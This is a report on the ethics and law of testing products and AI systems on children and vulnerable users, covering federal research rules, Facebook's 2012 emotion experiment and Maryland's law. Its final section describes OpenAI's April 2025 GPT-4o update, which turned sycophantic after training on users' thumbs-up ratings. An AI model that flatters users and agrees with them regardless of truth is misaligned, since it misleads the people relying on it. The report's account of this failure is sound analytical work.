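# Ethical and regulatory rules for testing AI systems on children and other vulnerable users

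## How research on children and other vulnerable people is regulated

Rules on research with human subjects determine who may run an experiment on another person, at what risk and with whose agreement. They are stricter for children than for adults. In the United States, a committee normally has to approve the study before it starts, a parent has to give permission, and a child who is old enough to be asked has to agree. Medical and behavioural researchers have worked under such rules for around half a century. Companies that build AI systems also run tests on people, and their users include children and other vulnerable users, meaning anyone whose age, illness, disability or situation makes harm more likely or free consent harder. But most of that testing counts as product development, and the people who wrote the research rules had hospitals and laboratories in mind.

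Company testing mostly takes one of three forms. The first is the A/B test, an experiment that shows randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. For example, a chatbot company might give one per cent of its users a model with a warmer tone, leave everyone else on the old one, and check after a week which group came back more often. Users typically don't know that a test is running.

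In a staged release, the company first gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for faults and complaints, and then widens the release or withdraws it. A staged release does not require a hypothesis or a comparison group, although an early stage often also serves as an A/B test.

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave badly to find its faults. The testers type what a malicious or desperate user might type and record the system's responses. Because the testers play the user themselves, red-teaming usually doesn't expose members of the public to those responses.

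### The Belmont principles and the meaning of "research"

The American rules are based on the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in April 1979. Congress had created the commission in 1974 and told it to identify the principles that should underlie research on people. The report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps on its website, names three principles.

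Respect for persons requires treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those who cannot fully do so because of immaturity, illness or disability. How much protection someone needs depends on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit, and the commission wanted any judgement that a person lacks autonomy to be reassessed periodically. Beneficence is the duty to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it, and an investigator violates this principle by recruiting from a group merely because its members are easy to reach.

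The commission thought that research on children could be justified even when the participants gained nothing, because such research produces treatments for childhood diseases and sometimes reveals that an accepted practice is dangerous. But it left open whether to allow studies that carry more than minimal risk and offer the child no direct benefit. Some people argued that such studies should not be allowed. Others answered that a ban would block much research that held great promise for future children. The tiers that HHS later wrote into its regulations are more or less a compromise between these two positions.

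The commission also had to distinguish research from ordinary practice, since only research would go to review. It counted an activity as research if it was designed to test a hypothesis and draw general conclusions. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment to help one patient is practising medicine, even if the treatment is experimental. The commission's general rule was that any activity with an element of research should undergo review.

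The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects, defines research as a "systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). This definition depends on the purpose of the investigation, so it is hard to apply to A/B tests. A company that randomises its users to choose between two welcome screens is being systematic, but its purpose is to make a decision about one product. If the same company randomises teenagers to learn whether flattery makes them more dependent on a chatbot, and intends to publish the results, it is much closer to the definition. Many tests serve both purposes, and an outsider can't easily tell which one the designers had in mind.

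Under the Common Rule, an activity that meets the definition of research counts as research even if it is part of a programme with another purpose, such as a service. The rule also lists activities that it deems not to be research, including journalism, public health surveillance, criminal investigation and national security operations, but product testing is not on the list. So it seems hard to argue that a company experiment can never be research in the legal sense. Whether the rule binds the company is a separate and much easier question.

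The regulation also defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or handles identifiable private information. "Intervention" includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, which on a plain reading covers changing what a person sees on a screen.

### What a review board does

An institutional review board (IRB), which many other countries call a research ethics committee, applies these rules. It has at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review except to supply information. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it must review riskier research again at least once a year. It may send someone to observe how the researchers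 obtain consent. It can also suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge, that the choice of subjects is fair, and that the arrangements for consent, safety monitoring and privacy are adequate. Under the HHS text, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. In an experiment testing a persuasive chatbot on two hundred teenagers, for example, the board would consider what the chatbot might do to those teenagers, but not what the finished product might do to millions of other people.

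For some minimal-risk research, one experienced board member can review the application alone. That member can approve it, but only the full board can reject it.

### The four tiers for research on children

Subpart D, the additional US rules for research on children (45 CFR 46.401 to 46.409), sorts studies by risk and by what the child stands to gain. The tiers start from minimal risk, which means that the likelihood and size of any harm or discomfort are no greater than people ordinarily meet "in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. The table gives the conditions for each tier in the current HHS text. Every tier also requires adequate arrangements for seeking the parents' permission and the child's own agreement.

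| Section | Risk and benefit | What the reviewers must find | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 | No more than minimal risk | Nothing further | One may be enough |
| 405 | More than minimal risk, with the prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the available alternatives | One may be enough |
| 406 | More than minimal risk, no direct benefit | The risk is only a minor increase over minimal; the experience resembles what the children already meet or expect to meet; the study is likely to yield knowledge of vital importance about their disorder or condition | Both |
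| 407 | Fits none of the tiers above | The board finds a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children; the Secretary of HHS then decides, after expert advice and public comment | Both |

Some invented examples show how these sections would apply to AI studies. Asking fourteen-year-olds to solve algebra problems with one of two tutoring chatbots would presumably fall under section 404. A trial of a therapy chatbot for depressed sixteen-year-olds belongs under section 405, because the children might get better, and the board would have to compare the chatbot with the alternatives available to them, such as counselling. A study that showed teenagers with an eating disorder various chatbot replies about food, only to learn how they react, could be approved under section 406 if the added risk was slight and the knowledge about the disorder was important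 enough.

Under section 406, the knowledge a study seeks must concern the subjects' own "disorder or condition". Suppose researchers recruit healthy fifteen-year-olds to find out whether a companion chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. The board judges the risk to be more than minimal, and nobody expects the participants to benefit. The children have no disorder, and being fifteen may not count as a condition. If it does not, no local board could approve the study, and it would need federal review under section 407.

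That last route is deliberately slow. The institution sends the full protocol, the permission and assent documents and its board's minutes to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees these rules. After a panel of experts advises and the public comments, the Secretary may conclude that the study fits one of the ordinary tiers. Otherwise, the Secretary can approve it if it addresses a serious problem in children's health or welfare and the researchers will follow sound ethical principles. Under HHS guidance on research with children, the approval can come with conditions.

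### Whose daily life sets the standard

Nearly everything in these tiers depends on where minimal risk ends. The definition does not specify whether a board should measure risk against the daily life of an ordinary healthy child or that of the children in the study.

In its 1977 report on research involving children, the commission that wrote the Belmont Report defined minimal risk by reference to the daily lives and routine examinations of healthy children. HHS dropped the word "healthy" when it issued its regulations in 1981, explaining that it meant the daily lives of the research subjects themselves. In 2004 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that boards measure risk against the normal experience of average, healthy children, and HHS's own advisory committee on human research took much the same view the following year. The wording of the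 regulation has not changed. The HHS guidance refers to "normal daily life", which may point to healthy children but does not settle the question.

The objection to using the subjects' own lives as the baseline is that it is unfair. A child in a violent neighbourhood or with a painful illness faces more harm in an ordinary week than other children do, so on this reading researchers could expose that child to more harm and still call the risk minimal. The children who are already worst off would become the easiest to experiment on, which is roughly what the principle of justice forbids. However, a child who has had many blood tests may find another one less frightening than a healthy child would find a first, and a standard that ignores this could hold up useful research on sick children. The fairness argument seems stronger, mainly because section 406 already allows procedures that are familiar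 to sick children, under tighter conditions.

Neither reading works well for AI products. If a lonely thirteen-year-old already talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a day, an experiment with a similar chatbot adds little to that child's daily life. Using a healthy child's daily life as the standard helps only while most healthy children don't use such products. Once they do, exposure to a chatbot is an ordinary part of childhood, whether or not anyone has shown it to be safe. A board could argue that daily life means its unavoidable hazards rather than whatever is popular, but the definition doesn't require that interpretation.

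### Permission, assent and their waivers

Children cannot legally give informed consent. Subpart D replaces consent with parental permission, which is a parent's or guardian's agreement to the child's participation, and assent, which is the child's own affirmative agreement. Who counts as a child depends on state law and on the procedure. In most states adulthood begins at eighteen, but where a sixteen-year-old may lawfully consent to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection, for example, they can also consent to research that involves only that treatment.

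The board may accept one parent's permission for research under sections 404 and 405. Research under sections 406 and 407 requires permission from both parents, unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child. The second parent's permission is a safeguard for studies in which a child takes on risk for other people's benefit.

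A child assents only by actively agreeing to take part, so going along without objecting does not count. A notice in an app's terms of use with an opt-out switch would clearly fail this test. The board decides whether the children are capable of assenting, based on their age, maturity and psychological state, and it can decide for the whole group or child by child. According to the HHS guidance, adolescents should get information much like an adult's, while for younger children it may be better to explain what taking part will be like, how long it will last and whether anything will hurt. Where the board has required assent, a child's refusal overrides a parent's permission. A child who wants to take part still needs a parent's permission unless the board has waived it.

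A board can waive children's assent on three grounds. The children may be too young or too impaired to be consulted. The study may offer an important benefit to their health or well-being that they cannot get outside it, in which case the parents can override a child's refusal. Or the study may meet the conditions under which a board could waive an adult's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), an overview for members of Congress, lists those conditions: the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the study would not be practicable without the waiver.

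A board can waive parental permission under the same conditions. It can also waive permission for children whom it would do little to protect, such as neglected or abused children (the regulation's example). In that case, the board must put another protection in place, such as an independent advocate, and the waiver must not conflict with other law.

Under these waivers, a board could lawfully approve a low-risk A/B test on children without any parent or child knowing, if it found that asking permission would make the study impracticable. In such a case, the rules guarantee that people with no stake in the result have reviewed the plan and agreed that nobody needs to be asked.

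### Who has to follow the rules

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. Fifteen other departments and agencies adopted Subpart A, the general part, when HHS published it in 1991. Subpart D, as written, covers only research on children that HHS itself conducts or supports. Research therefore usually comes under these rules because it receives federal money. Neither applies to a company that pays for its own experiments on its own users, except where state law extends the Common Rule to private research.

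Institutions can also choose to apply the federal rules to research without federal funding. Any institution that does federally funded research on people must file a written assurance that it will comply with the rules. For many years, the standard form let an institution check a box promising to treat all its research on people the same way, whoever funded it. The agencies said in 2017 that they planned to remove this option. OHRP's *February/March Newsletter* (2026) announced a revised form for March 2026, intended to reduce burden and clarify how the rules apply to research that HHS conducts or supports. The newsletter does not mention the checkbox. A university can still require review of all its staff's research, as many have long done, but without a promise to the government, this requirement is the university's own policy, which it can change.

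The third way research can come under regulation is through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose rules on consent (21 CFR 50) and review boards (21 CFR 56) apply based on the product being tested, regardless of who funds the research. A company testing a new drug or medical device on people needs a board's approval even if it has never received federal funding, and part 50 includes safeguards for children that closely match Subpart D. Whether these rules cover a chatbot depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Software offered as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device, but a chatbot offered as a friend generally won't, even if depressed teenagers use it in much the same way.

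In a hypothetical experiment, for example, half of a group of thirteen-year-olds use a homework chatbot that praises them lavishly, and the other half use a neutral one. After two weeks, the experimenters compare how long each group used its chatbot and how the children feel about their own ability.

If psychologists at a university run this study with a grant from the National Institutes of Health, which is part of HHS, they need a board's approval before they recruit anyone. They cannot easily claim an exemption. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless behavioural experiments, such as playing an online game, but only for adults who have agreed in advance. It also exempts many surveys and interviews, but HHS withholds that exemption when the subjects are children. The exemption for ordinary classroom teaching methods does cover children, but this study takes place at home. The board would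 probably put the experiment under section 404, ask for one parent's permission and each child's assent, and want to know what happens if a child becomes upset. It could stop the study if something went wrong.

If the company behind the chatbot runs the identical test on thirteen-year-olds who already have accounts, the children face the same risk. No federal research rule requires board review, a parent's permission or a child's assent, because no federal agency supports the work and the product is not a medical device. Privacy and consumer law may restrict what the company does with the data, but anyone who reviews the experiment beforehand or can halt it works for the company. Publishing the results could affect whether the test counts as research, but the federal rules would still not apply, because publication does not change who paid for the test.

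If the company removes the children's identities after the experiment and then gives the records to the university, the psychologists may be able to analyse them without board review, because the Common Rule does not cover information about subjects whom a researcher cannot readily identify. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service doubt that the distinction between identifiable and non-identifiable data still holds, because AI has made it much easier to work out whom an anonymous record describes. The regulation requires agencies to re-examine the definition of identifiable information at least every four years, but even a stricter definition would protect only the children's data and would not regulate the experiment itself.

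### Prisoners, people with impaired judgement and people in distress

The regulations treat other vulnerable groups unevenly. Subpart B has rules for pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, and Subpart C has rules for prisoners. The Belmont commission considered prisoners a hard case because respect for persons suggests that they should be free to volunteer, but prison conditions may pressure them into research they would otherwise refuse. The ordinary exemptions do not apply to research on prisoners unless a study is aimed at a broader population and includes prisoners only incidentally. When research under sections 406 and 407 includes children in state care, known as wards, the board must appoint an advocate for the child who has no connection to the study or to the institution in charge of the child. The study must also either concern the children's status as wards or take place somewhere,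 such as a school, where most of the subjects are not wards.

Adults with impaired judgement have no subpart of their own. The Common Rule lists them, along with children, prisoners and economically or educationally disadvantaged people, as a group vulnerable to "coercion or undue influence". Boards should be alert to their special problems and include additional safeguards, and a board that often reviews such research should consider adding a member who knows the group. A legally authorised representative can consent for someone who cannot. For these adults, the rule sets no tiers of risk, does not require assent, and does not limit the risk of a study that offers them no benefit.

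A person in acute distress may not fit any of these categories. An adult who opens a chatbot after a bereavement has full legal capacity, and the distress may or may not count as "impaired decision-making capacity" while it lasts. The regulation introduces its list of vulnerable groups with "such as", so a board could add to the list, but any added protection would depend on that board's judgement.

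### Changes to the rules since 2023

The four tiers for research on children are still essentially those of 1983. In October 2024, HHS (2024) updated Subparts B, C and D to match the version of the Common Rule that took effect in 2018, but stated that it was making no substantive amendments.

In December 2023 the FDA issued a final rule that lets review boards waive or alter consent in clinical investigations of no more than minimal risk, with safeguards for the subjects (Ropes & Gray, 2024). This brought the FDA's rules closer to the Common Rule, as Congress had required in 2016. The FDA proposed further alignment in September 2022 but had not finalised the main proposal by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another proposal, to have a single board review a study for all of its sites, was also still pending in summer 2026 (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

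Larger changes to the Common Rule may be coming. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a revision of Subpart A under the heading of reducing regulatory burden. The revision would add exemptions for certain low-risk research and lighten the review of trivial changes to a study. In September 2026 the political commentator Allison Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, pointed to an official notice of the coming proposal and reported that the proposal would redefine "undue influence". The protection of adults with impaired judgement largely depends on that phrase. Gill, a fierce critic of the administration, expects a rollback. HHS says that the current rules are ambiguous and that protections should focus on high-risk research. It had not yet published the proposed text, so either description could turn out to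 be right.

New exemptions might affect research on children less than they appear to. Subpart D lists by number the exemptions that apply to research on children, so an exemption added to Subpart A would presumably cover that research only if HHS also amended the list. None of the changes HHS has given as examples would extend the rule to privately funded product testing.

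## Facebook's 2012 emotion experiment and the dispute over A/B tests

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It hid some cheerful posts by friends from some feeds and some gloomy ones from others, to see whether the mood of the users' own posts would change. The results, published in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), caused an outcry over a kind of test that web companies ran all the time.

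### What Facebook did and found

*Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, 2014) describes two experiments that ran at the same time. Kramer was on Facebook's data science team, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time of the study. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. In one experiment, each time a user loaded the feed, each positive post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user. The other experiment did the same with negative posts. An omitted post could still appear on a later visit, and it stayed visible on the page of the friend who wrote it.

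Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. That share had to differ between the two control groups because 46.8 per cent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 per cent a negative one. Hiding a tenth of the positive posts in a user's feed removes about 4.7 per cent of all posts in it, so the matching control user had to lose 4.7 per cent too.

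The researchers measured the percentage of positive and negative words in what users wrote that week. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words was 0.1 percentage points lower than in the control group, and the share of negative words was 0.04 points higher. Among users who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words was 0.07 points lower and the share of positive words was 0.06 points higher. The average participant who posted anything wrote about 200 words, so the largest effect was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The standardised effect sizes were 0.02 or less, and 0.2 is usually considered small. The researchers argued in the paper that small effects add up on a site of Facebook's size, to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

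The experiment may not have changed anyone's mood. People may write less cheerfully because their friends just did, without feeling any worse, and a word count scores "not happy" as positive. An average also can't show whether a few already depressed users had a bad week. The paper reports no attempt to find such users.

Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. This result has the most obvious commercial use, and the paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are "more engaging". In a statement that Yarkoni (2014) quotes in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, Kramer said the team ran the experiment because it wanted to check the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and because it was concerned that friends' negativity might put people off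 visiting Facebook.

Facebook apparently did not screen out minors. Anyone who viewed the site in English could be selected, and Facebook accepted users from the age of thirteen. The paper mentions no age limit. In a 2014 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry of the University of Maryland Carey School of Law noted that the company had acknowledged the study may have included minors. Facebook has not published the number. Any thirteen-year-old in the sample took part without parental permission and without giving assent.

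### Why no review board looked at it

Cornell had promised the federal government that it would apply the Common Rule to all its research on people, regardless of who funded it. But its review board decided that this study did not require its review. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces the university's statement, which says that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on human subjects because Facebook had conducted the research independently and he had seen only the results, not the data. The university said the Cornell researchers had taken part in initial discussions, analyzed the results and helped with the paper.

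That account is hard to reconcile with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. Grimmelmann and Henry called the board's reasoning untenable, since it would let any university researcher design an experiment and hand the forbidden part to a company. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, called this "IRB laundering". Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, seems to have had a different impression. She told a reporter that the authors had said they had Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset", in an exchange that Retraction Watch reprinted. If the data had already existed, the board would have had only an analysis to consider, but Cornell researchers had been involved before Facebook collected any.

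In July 2014 PNAS published an expression of concern, a notice that a journal has doubts about a paper's conduct or findings. Verma (2014), the editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He defended the decision to publish, but wrote that Facebook's practices might not have been "fully consistent" with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

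### The case against the test

Facebook claimed that users had consented because everyone accepts its Data Use Policy on joining. The version in force in January 2012 did not mention research, and Facebook changed the policy that May, four months after the experiment, according to the privacy group EPIC. Even the later wording would not have helped much. Grimmelmann and Henry pointed out that both versions cover what Facebook does with information about its users, but neither mentions that Facebook may alter what users see in order to study them. Facebook gave users no description of the study or its risks and nobody to contact, and they could not withdraw because they did not know they were in a study.

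Facebook had little internal oversight to take the place of consent. Albergotti (2014), in *Facebook Experiments Had Few Limits With Little Oversight*, interviewed Andrew Ledvina, who joined the data science team the month after the experiment. "Anyone on that team could run a test," Ledvina said, and he recalled running one with a product manager without telling anyone else at the company. In another test, Facebook told thousands of users that it was locking them out because it believed they were robots or using fake names, although it knew most of them were real people. The test was meant to improve Facebook's defences against fraud, and nobody told the users about it afterwards.

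The lack of review seems a more serious fault than the lack of consent. A review board might have waived consent, since telling people that you are about to hide their friends' happy posts would probably spoil the result. Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, argued within days of the outcry that a board could legitimately have approved the experiment. But the board would first have had to ask about minors and users at risk of depression, and whether to tell people about the experiment after it ended. There is no sign that anyone at Facebook had to answer those questions in 2012.

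### Meyer's reply

Meyer gave the fullest reply to the critics in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, which the Colorado Technology Law Journal (2015) published in the same issue as Grimmelmann's article. Facebook has to rank posts somehow, and no ranking is neutral. It could have changed the ranking for every user at once, as web companies do constantly, and hardly anyone would have asked about consent. The change would then have affected every user indefinitely, instead of several hundred thousand for a week, and without a comparison group the company would have learned little about its effects. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the tendency to see the experiment as the dangerous part and overlook the untested practice it examines.

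She and her colleagues then tested whether people think this way. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, in nine domains from healthcare to the design of self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from a procedure in which doctors insert a tube into a vein. Some participants read that the director prints a safety checklist on the back of every doctor's badge, and others that the director hangs it on the wall as a poster. A third group read that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other and after a year adopts whichever saves more lives. Each participant rated how appropriate the decision was.

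People often rated the experiment as inappropriate even though others found both the badge and the poster acceptable. The effect was just as strong among participants with more education and better knowledge of science, and among professionals in the relevant field. It persisted when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other. Some participants seemed to think that imposing a policy on half of a population requires consent but imposing it on everyone does not. Others seemed to think that experts should already know what works. No single explanation accounted for the whole effect.

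Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn objected in 2019 that the averages could mislead, because each person had judged only one decision. Suppose half the public dislikes badges and the other half dislikes posters. Each policy alone gets a middling score, but everybody dislikes something in the experiment comparing them, so it scores worst even if nobody minds experiments as such. In their own work on corporate experiments, they found that people disliked an experiment no more than the worst policy in it. Heck, Chabris and colleagues responded in *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare* (2020) with five studies in which each of 1,955 participants judged both the policies and the experiment. Many still disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. So the aversion seems to be real, though how common it is probably depends on the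 scenario.

These surveys show that many people hold experiments to a stricter standard than launches, but they don't settle who is right about Facebook, since one could remove the inconsistency by being stricter about launches. The Facebook case also differs from the hospital's, because the director means to adopt the better of two sensible policies, while Facebook probably never considered hiding happy posts from everyone. Meyer's comparison with an untested launch is therefore weaker for the users who had happy posts hidden from them, because that launch would probably never have happened. She can still answer that the experiment tested whether the existing feed was making people miserable, which was worth knowing.

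### Children and engagement

The reply is weaker when the users are children and the company measures engagement, meaning how much or how long people use a product, because it assumes that what the company learns will benefit users. Suppose a company has two versions of a feed and doesn't know which is more habit-forming. If it launches one without testing, it will pick the more habit-forming version about half the time, but if it tests both on thirteen-year-olds and keeps the one they use longest, it will pick that version nearly every time. Even if the test itself harms very few children, children as a group end up worse off than if the company had guessed.

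An ordinary review board would not necessarily catch this problem, because under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A better safeguard would be to change what the company measures. For example, it could track sleep or distress as well as time spent, and decide beforehand what result would stop the launch. The same problem affects chatbots, which companies also compare using A/B tests.

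Meyer's argument holds against a rule that bans experiments on minors but still lets companies launch new features to them. Under such a rule, every new feature children get would be untested or tested only on adults. Meyer compares testing with launching because companies usually face those two choices, but a legislator can add others. For example, a company could try a change on consenting adults first and then on a small number of teenagers with their parents' permission, though this would be slower than either of those.

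### Maryland's law and the lead-paint case

Maryland had closed the gap in the federal rules ten years before Facebook's experiment. Its law arose from a study of lead paint in Baltimore in the 1990s, run by the Kennedy Krieger Institute, which is associated with Johns Hopkins University. To learn how well cheaper, partial methods of removing lead paint worked, the researchers arranged for landlords to have homes partly treated and encouraged them to rent to families with young children. Over two years, the researchers measured the lead dust in the homes and the lead in the children's blood. Two families sued, alleging that the institute had found lead hazards in their homes and failed to warn them in time.

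A lower court held that the researchers owed the children no legal duty, but Maryland's highest court reversed that ruling in August 2001. Cathell (2001), writing for the court in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, said that researchers normally do owe such a duty, and that parents have no more right than researchers to put healthy children at risk in a study that offers them no treatment. The consent forms had not clearly explained that the children's blood would be used to measure how well the paint removal had worked. Cathell was just as critical of the Johns Hopkins review board. He wrote that review boards are primarily "in-house organs", and that this one had advised the researchers to describe the control group as gaining some benefit, which would have made the study easier to approve under the federal rules for children.

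The opinion at first seemed to forbid parents to enrol a child in any such study that carried "any risk". The court later explained that it meant risk beyond the minimal kind found in any endeavour. In *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (2005), a National Academies committee rejected a ban on enrolling children in research that does not directly benefit them and preferred the federal approach of weighing risks against benefits.

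The lead-paint study had federal money and a review board, so the existing rules already applied to it. But the case drew the legislature's attention to research that had neither, as did the death in June 2001 of Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. At a hearing that October, covered in Capital News Service's *Child Research Not Threatened by Court Ruling, Groups Assure Maryland Legislature* (2001), a state lawyer suggested extending regulation to research groups with no federal ties. House Bill 917 did so from October 1, 2002. The law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* (as of January 2025), requires anyone conducting research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, even if those regulations would not otherwise apply.

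The Maryland Attorney General (2002) confirmed in a letter reviewing the bill that this includes Subpart D, so a privately funded study of children in Maryland needs a board's approval, parental permission and assent, just as a federally funded one does. The federal exemptions still apply. The law also lets anyone who asks see review boards' minutes, with confidential material removed. The attorney general can go to court to stop unlawful research unless a federal agency has decided the case doesn't warrant an investigation, as the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal Note* (2002) explains.

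In September 2014 Grimmelmann and Henry asked the attorney general, Douglas Gansler, to use this power against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had told some users that they were good matches, contrary to its own algorithm's ratings. They argued that both companies had done research on people, that Maryland law covers all such research regardless of funding, and that neither company had obtained informed consent or a board's approval. In their letter, quoted by MediaPost, they wrote that the companies were in "blatant violation of Maryland law". Both companies denied wrongdoing. CBS News reported that Gansler's office said it would review the allegation, but apparently no court has ever considered the argument.

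Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* called the consequences of this reading nonsensical because it would turn ordinary product tests into violations of research ethics. That overstates the problem, since the Maryland law uses the federal definition of research, and many routine product tests may well fall outside it. Facebook's experiment, which was published in a scientific journal, fits the definition much better. The location of the experiment is a harder problem for Grimmelmann and Henry, because the attorney general's office describes the law as covering research conducted in Maryland, and Facebook ran its experiment from California. A court would have to decide whether changing what someone in Baltimore sees on their screen counts as conducting research there.

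If they are right, the law most burdens companies that publish their results. Facebook would have faced far less trouble if it had kept its results private. Clifford Lampe, a Michigan professor who had worked with the company's researchers, told Albergotti that it would be "a real loss for science" if Facebook stopped publishing.

### Review inside companies

Before the public knew about the experiment, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had proposed a way to fill the gap. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), he imagined a document like the Belmont Report for consumer research, commissioned by regulators or by industry. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then set up a small committee of employees from different fields, such as law and engineering, to apply the document's principles. The committee would quickly approve clearly beneficial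 projects and examine the rest more closely. Calo suggested that companies might in return get some protection from regulators for reviewed projects.

Facebook built something similar, without the public principles or the legal protection. By early 2014 it was sending research beyond routine product testing to a panel drawn from 50 internal experts, whom it declined to name. In-house experts, some of them from the data science team itself, further reviewed work meant for academic journals. In October 2014 the company announced a panel of senior staff from several teams, as Chapman (2014) reported in *Facebook tightens reins on research at social network*. The company also promised enhanced review for research on minors or sensitive topics. Meyer welcomed the announcement in a comment published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health-law centre at Harvard, but thought it impossible to judge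 the ethics of the new review process from what Facebook had said. *Evolving the IRB*, by two Facebook employees, Jackman and Kanerva (2016), later explained that trained managers screened proposals and passed the difficult ones to a standing group of five employees.

The panel was a real improvement on a team where anyone could run a test, but it fell short of what Grimmelmann and Henry had asked the FTC to require. They wanted it to include representatives of Facebook's users, and members who could reject a project without management overruling them. Federal rules already require review boards to have an outside member, and that did not prevent the lead-paint study. Facebook also decided which tests counted as routine product testing, and the panel never saw those. Some later US bills would require large platforms to have review boards.

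Some companies that build AI have comparable bodies. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, lists the Ethics Review Program at Microsoft Research and the Institutional Review Committee at Google DeepMind, where he works. He also checked whether AI papers that collected data from people reported an independent ethics review. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 163 of 304 such papers reported one in 2021 and 2022. At AAAI, another large conference, 53 of 534 did between 2021 and 2023. Some papers may not mention a review that took place, so these numbers probably understate how common review is, but psychologists would find them strikingly low.

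The public evidence for 2025 and 2026 is limited and concerns studies and advisers more than product tests. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) describes a 28-day randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran on how using ChatGPT affects emotional well-being. The trial had close to 1,000 participants and a review board's approval. In October 2025 OpenAI appointed a council of eight outside experts on well-being. The council advises the company, which remains responsible for its own decisions, so the council cannot refuse or halt a study as a review board can. It is not publicly known whether any leading chatbot company sends its live A/B tests to an ethics board, or whether such a board has ever stopped one.

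## OpenAI's April 2025 ChatGPT update and what its A/B tests missed

OpenAI has described one of its live tests in some detail because the version that won turned out badly. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Within days it found that the update had made the chatbot sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI published a short explanation on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

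### How OpenAI tested the update

The fault arose in training. To update a model, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

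OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the new model. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions without live users, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

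OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which could block a release if the results were bad. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, but also included questions about suicide and health. A chatbot could probably pass them even if it told an angry user that every grudge was justified.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

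In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI has not published how many users took part, how long the test ran or how much better the new model did.

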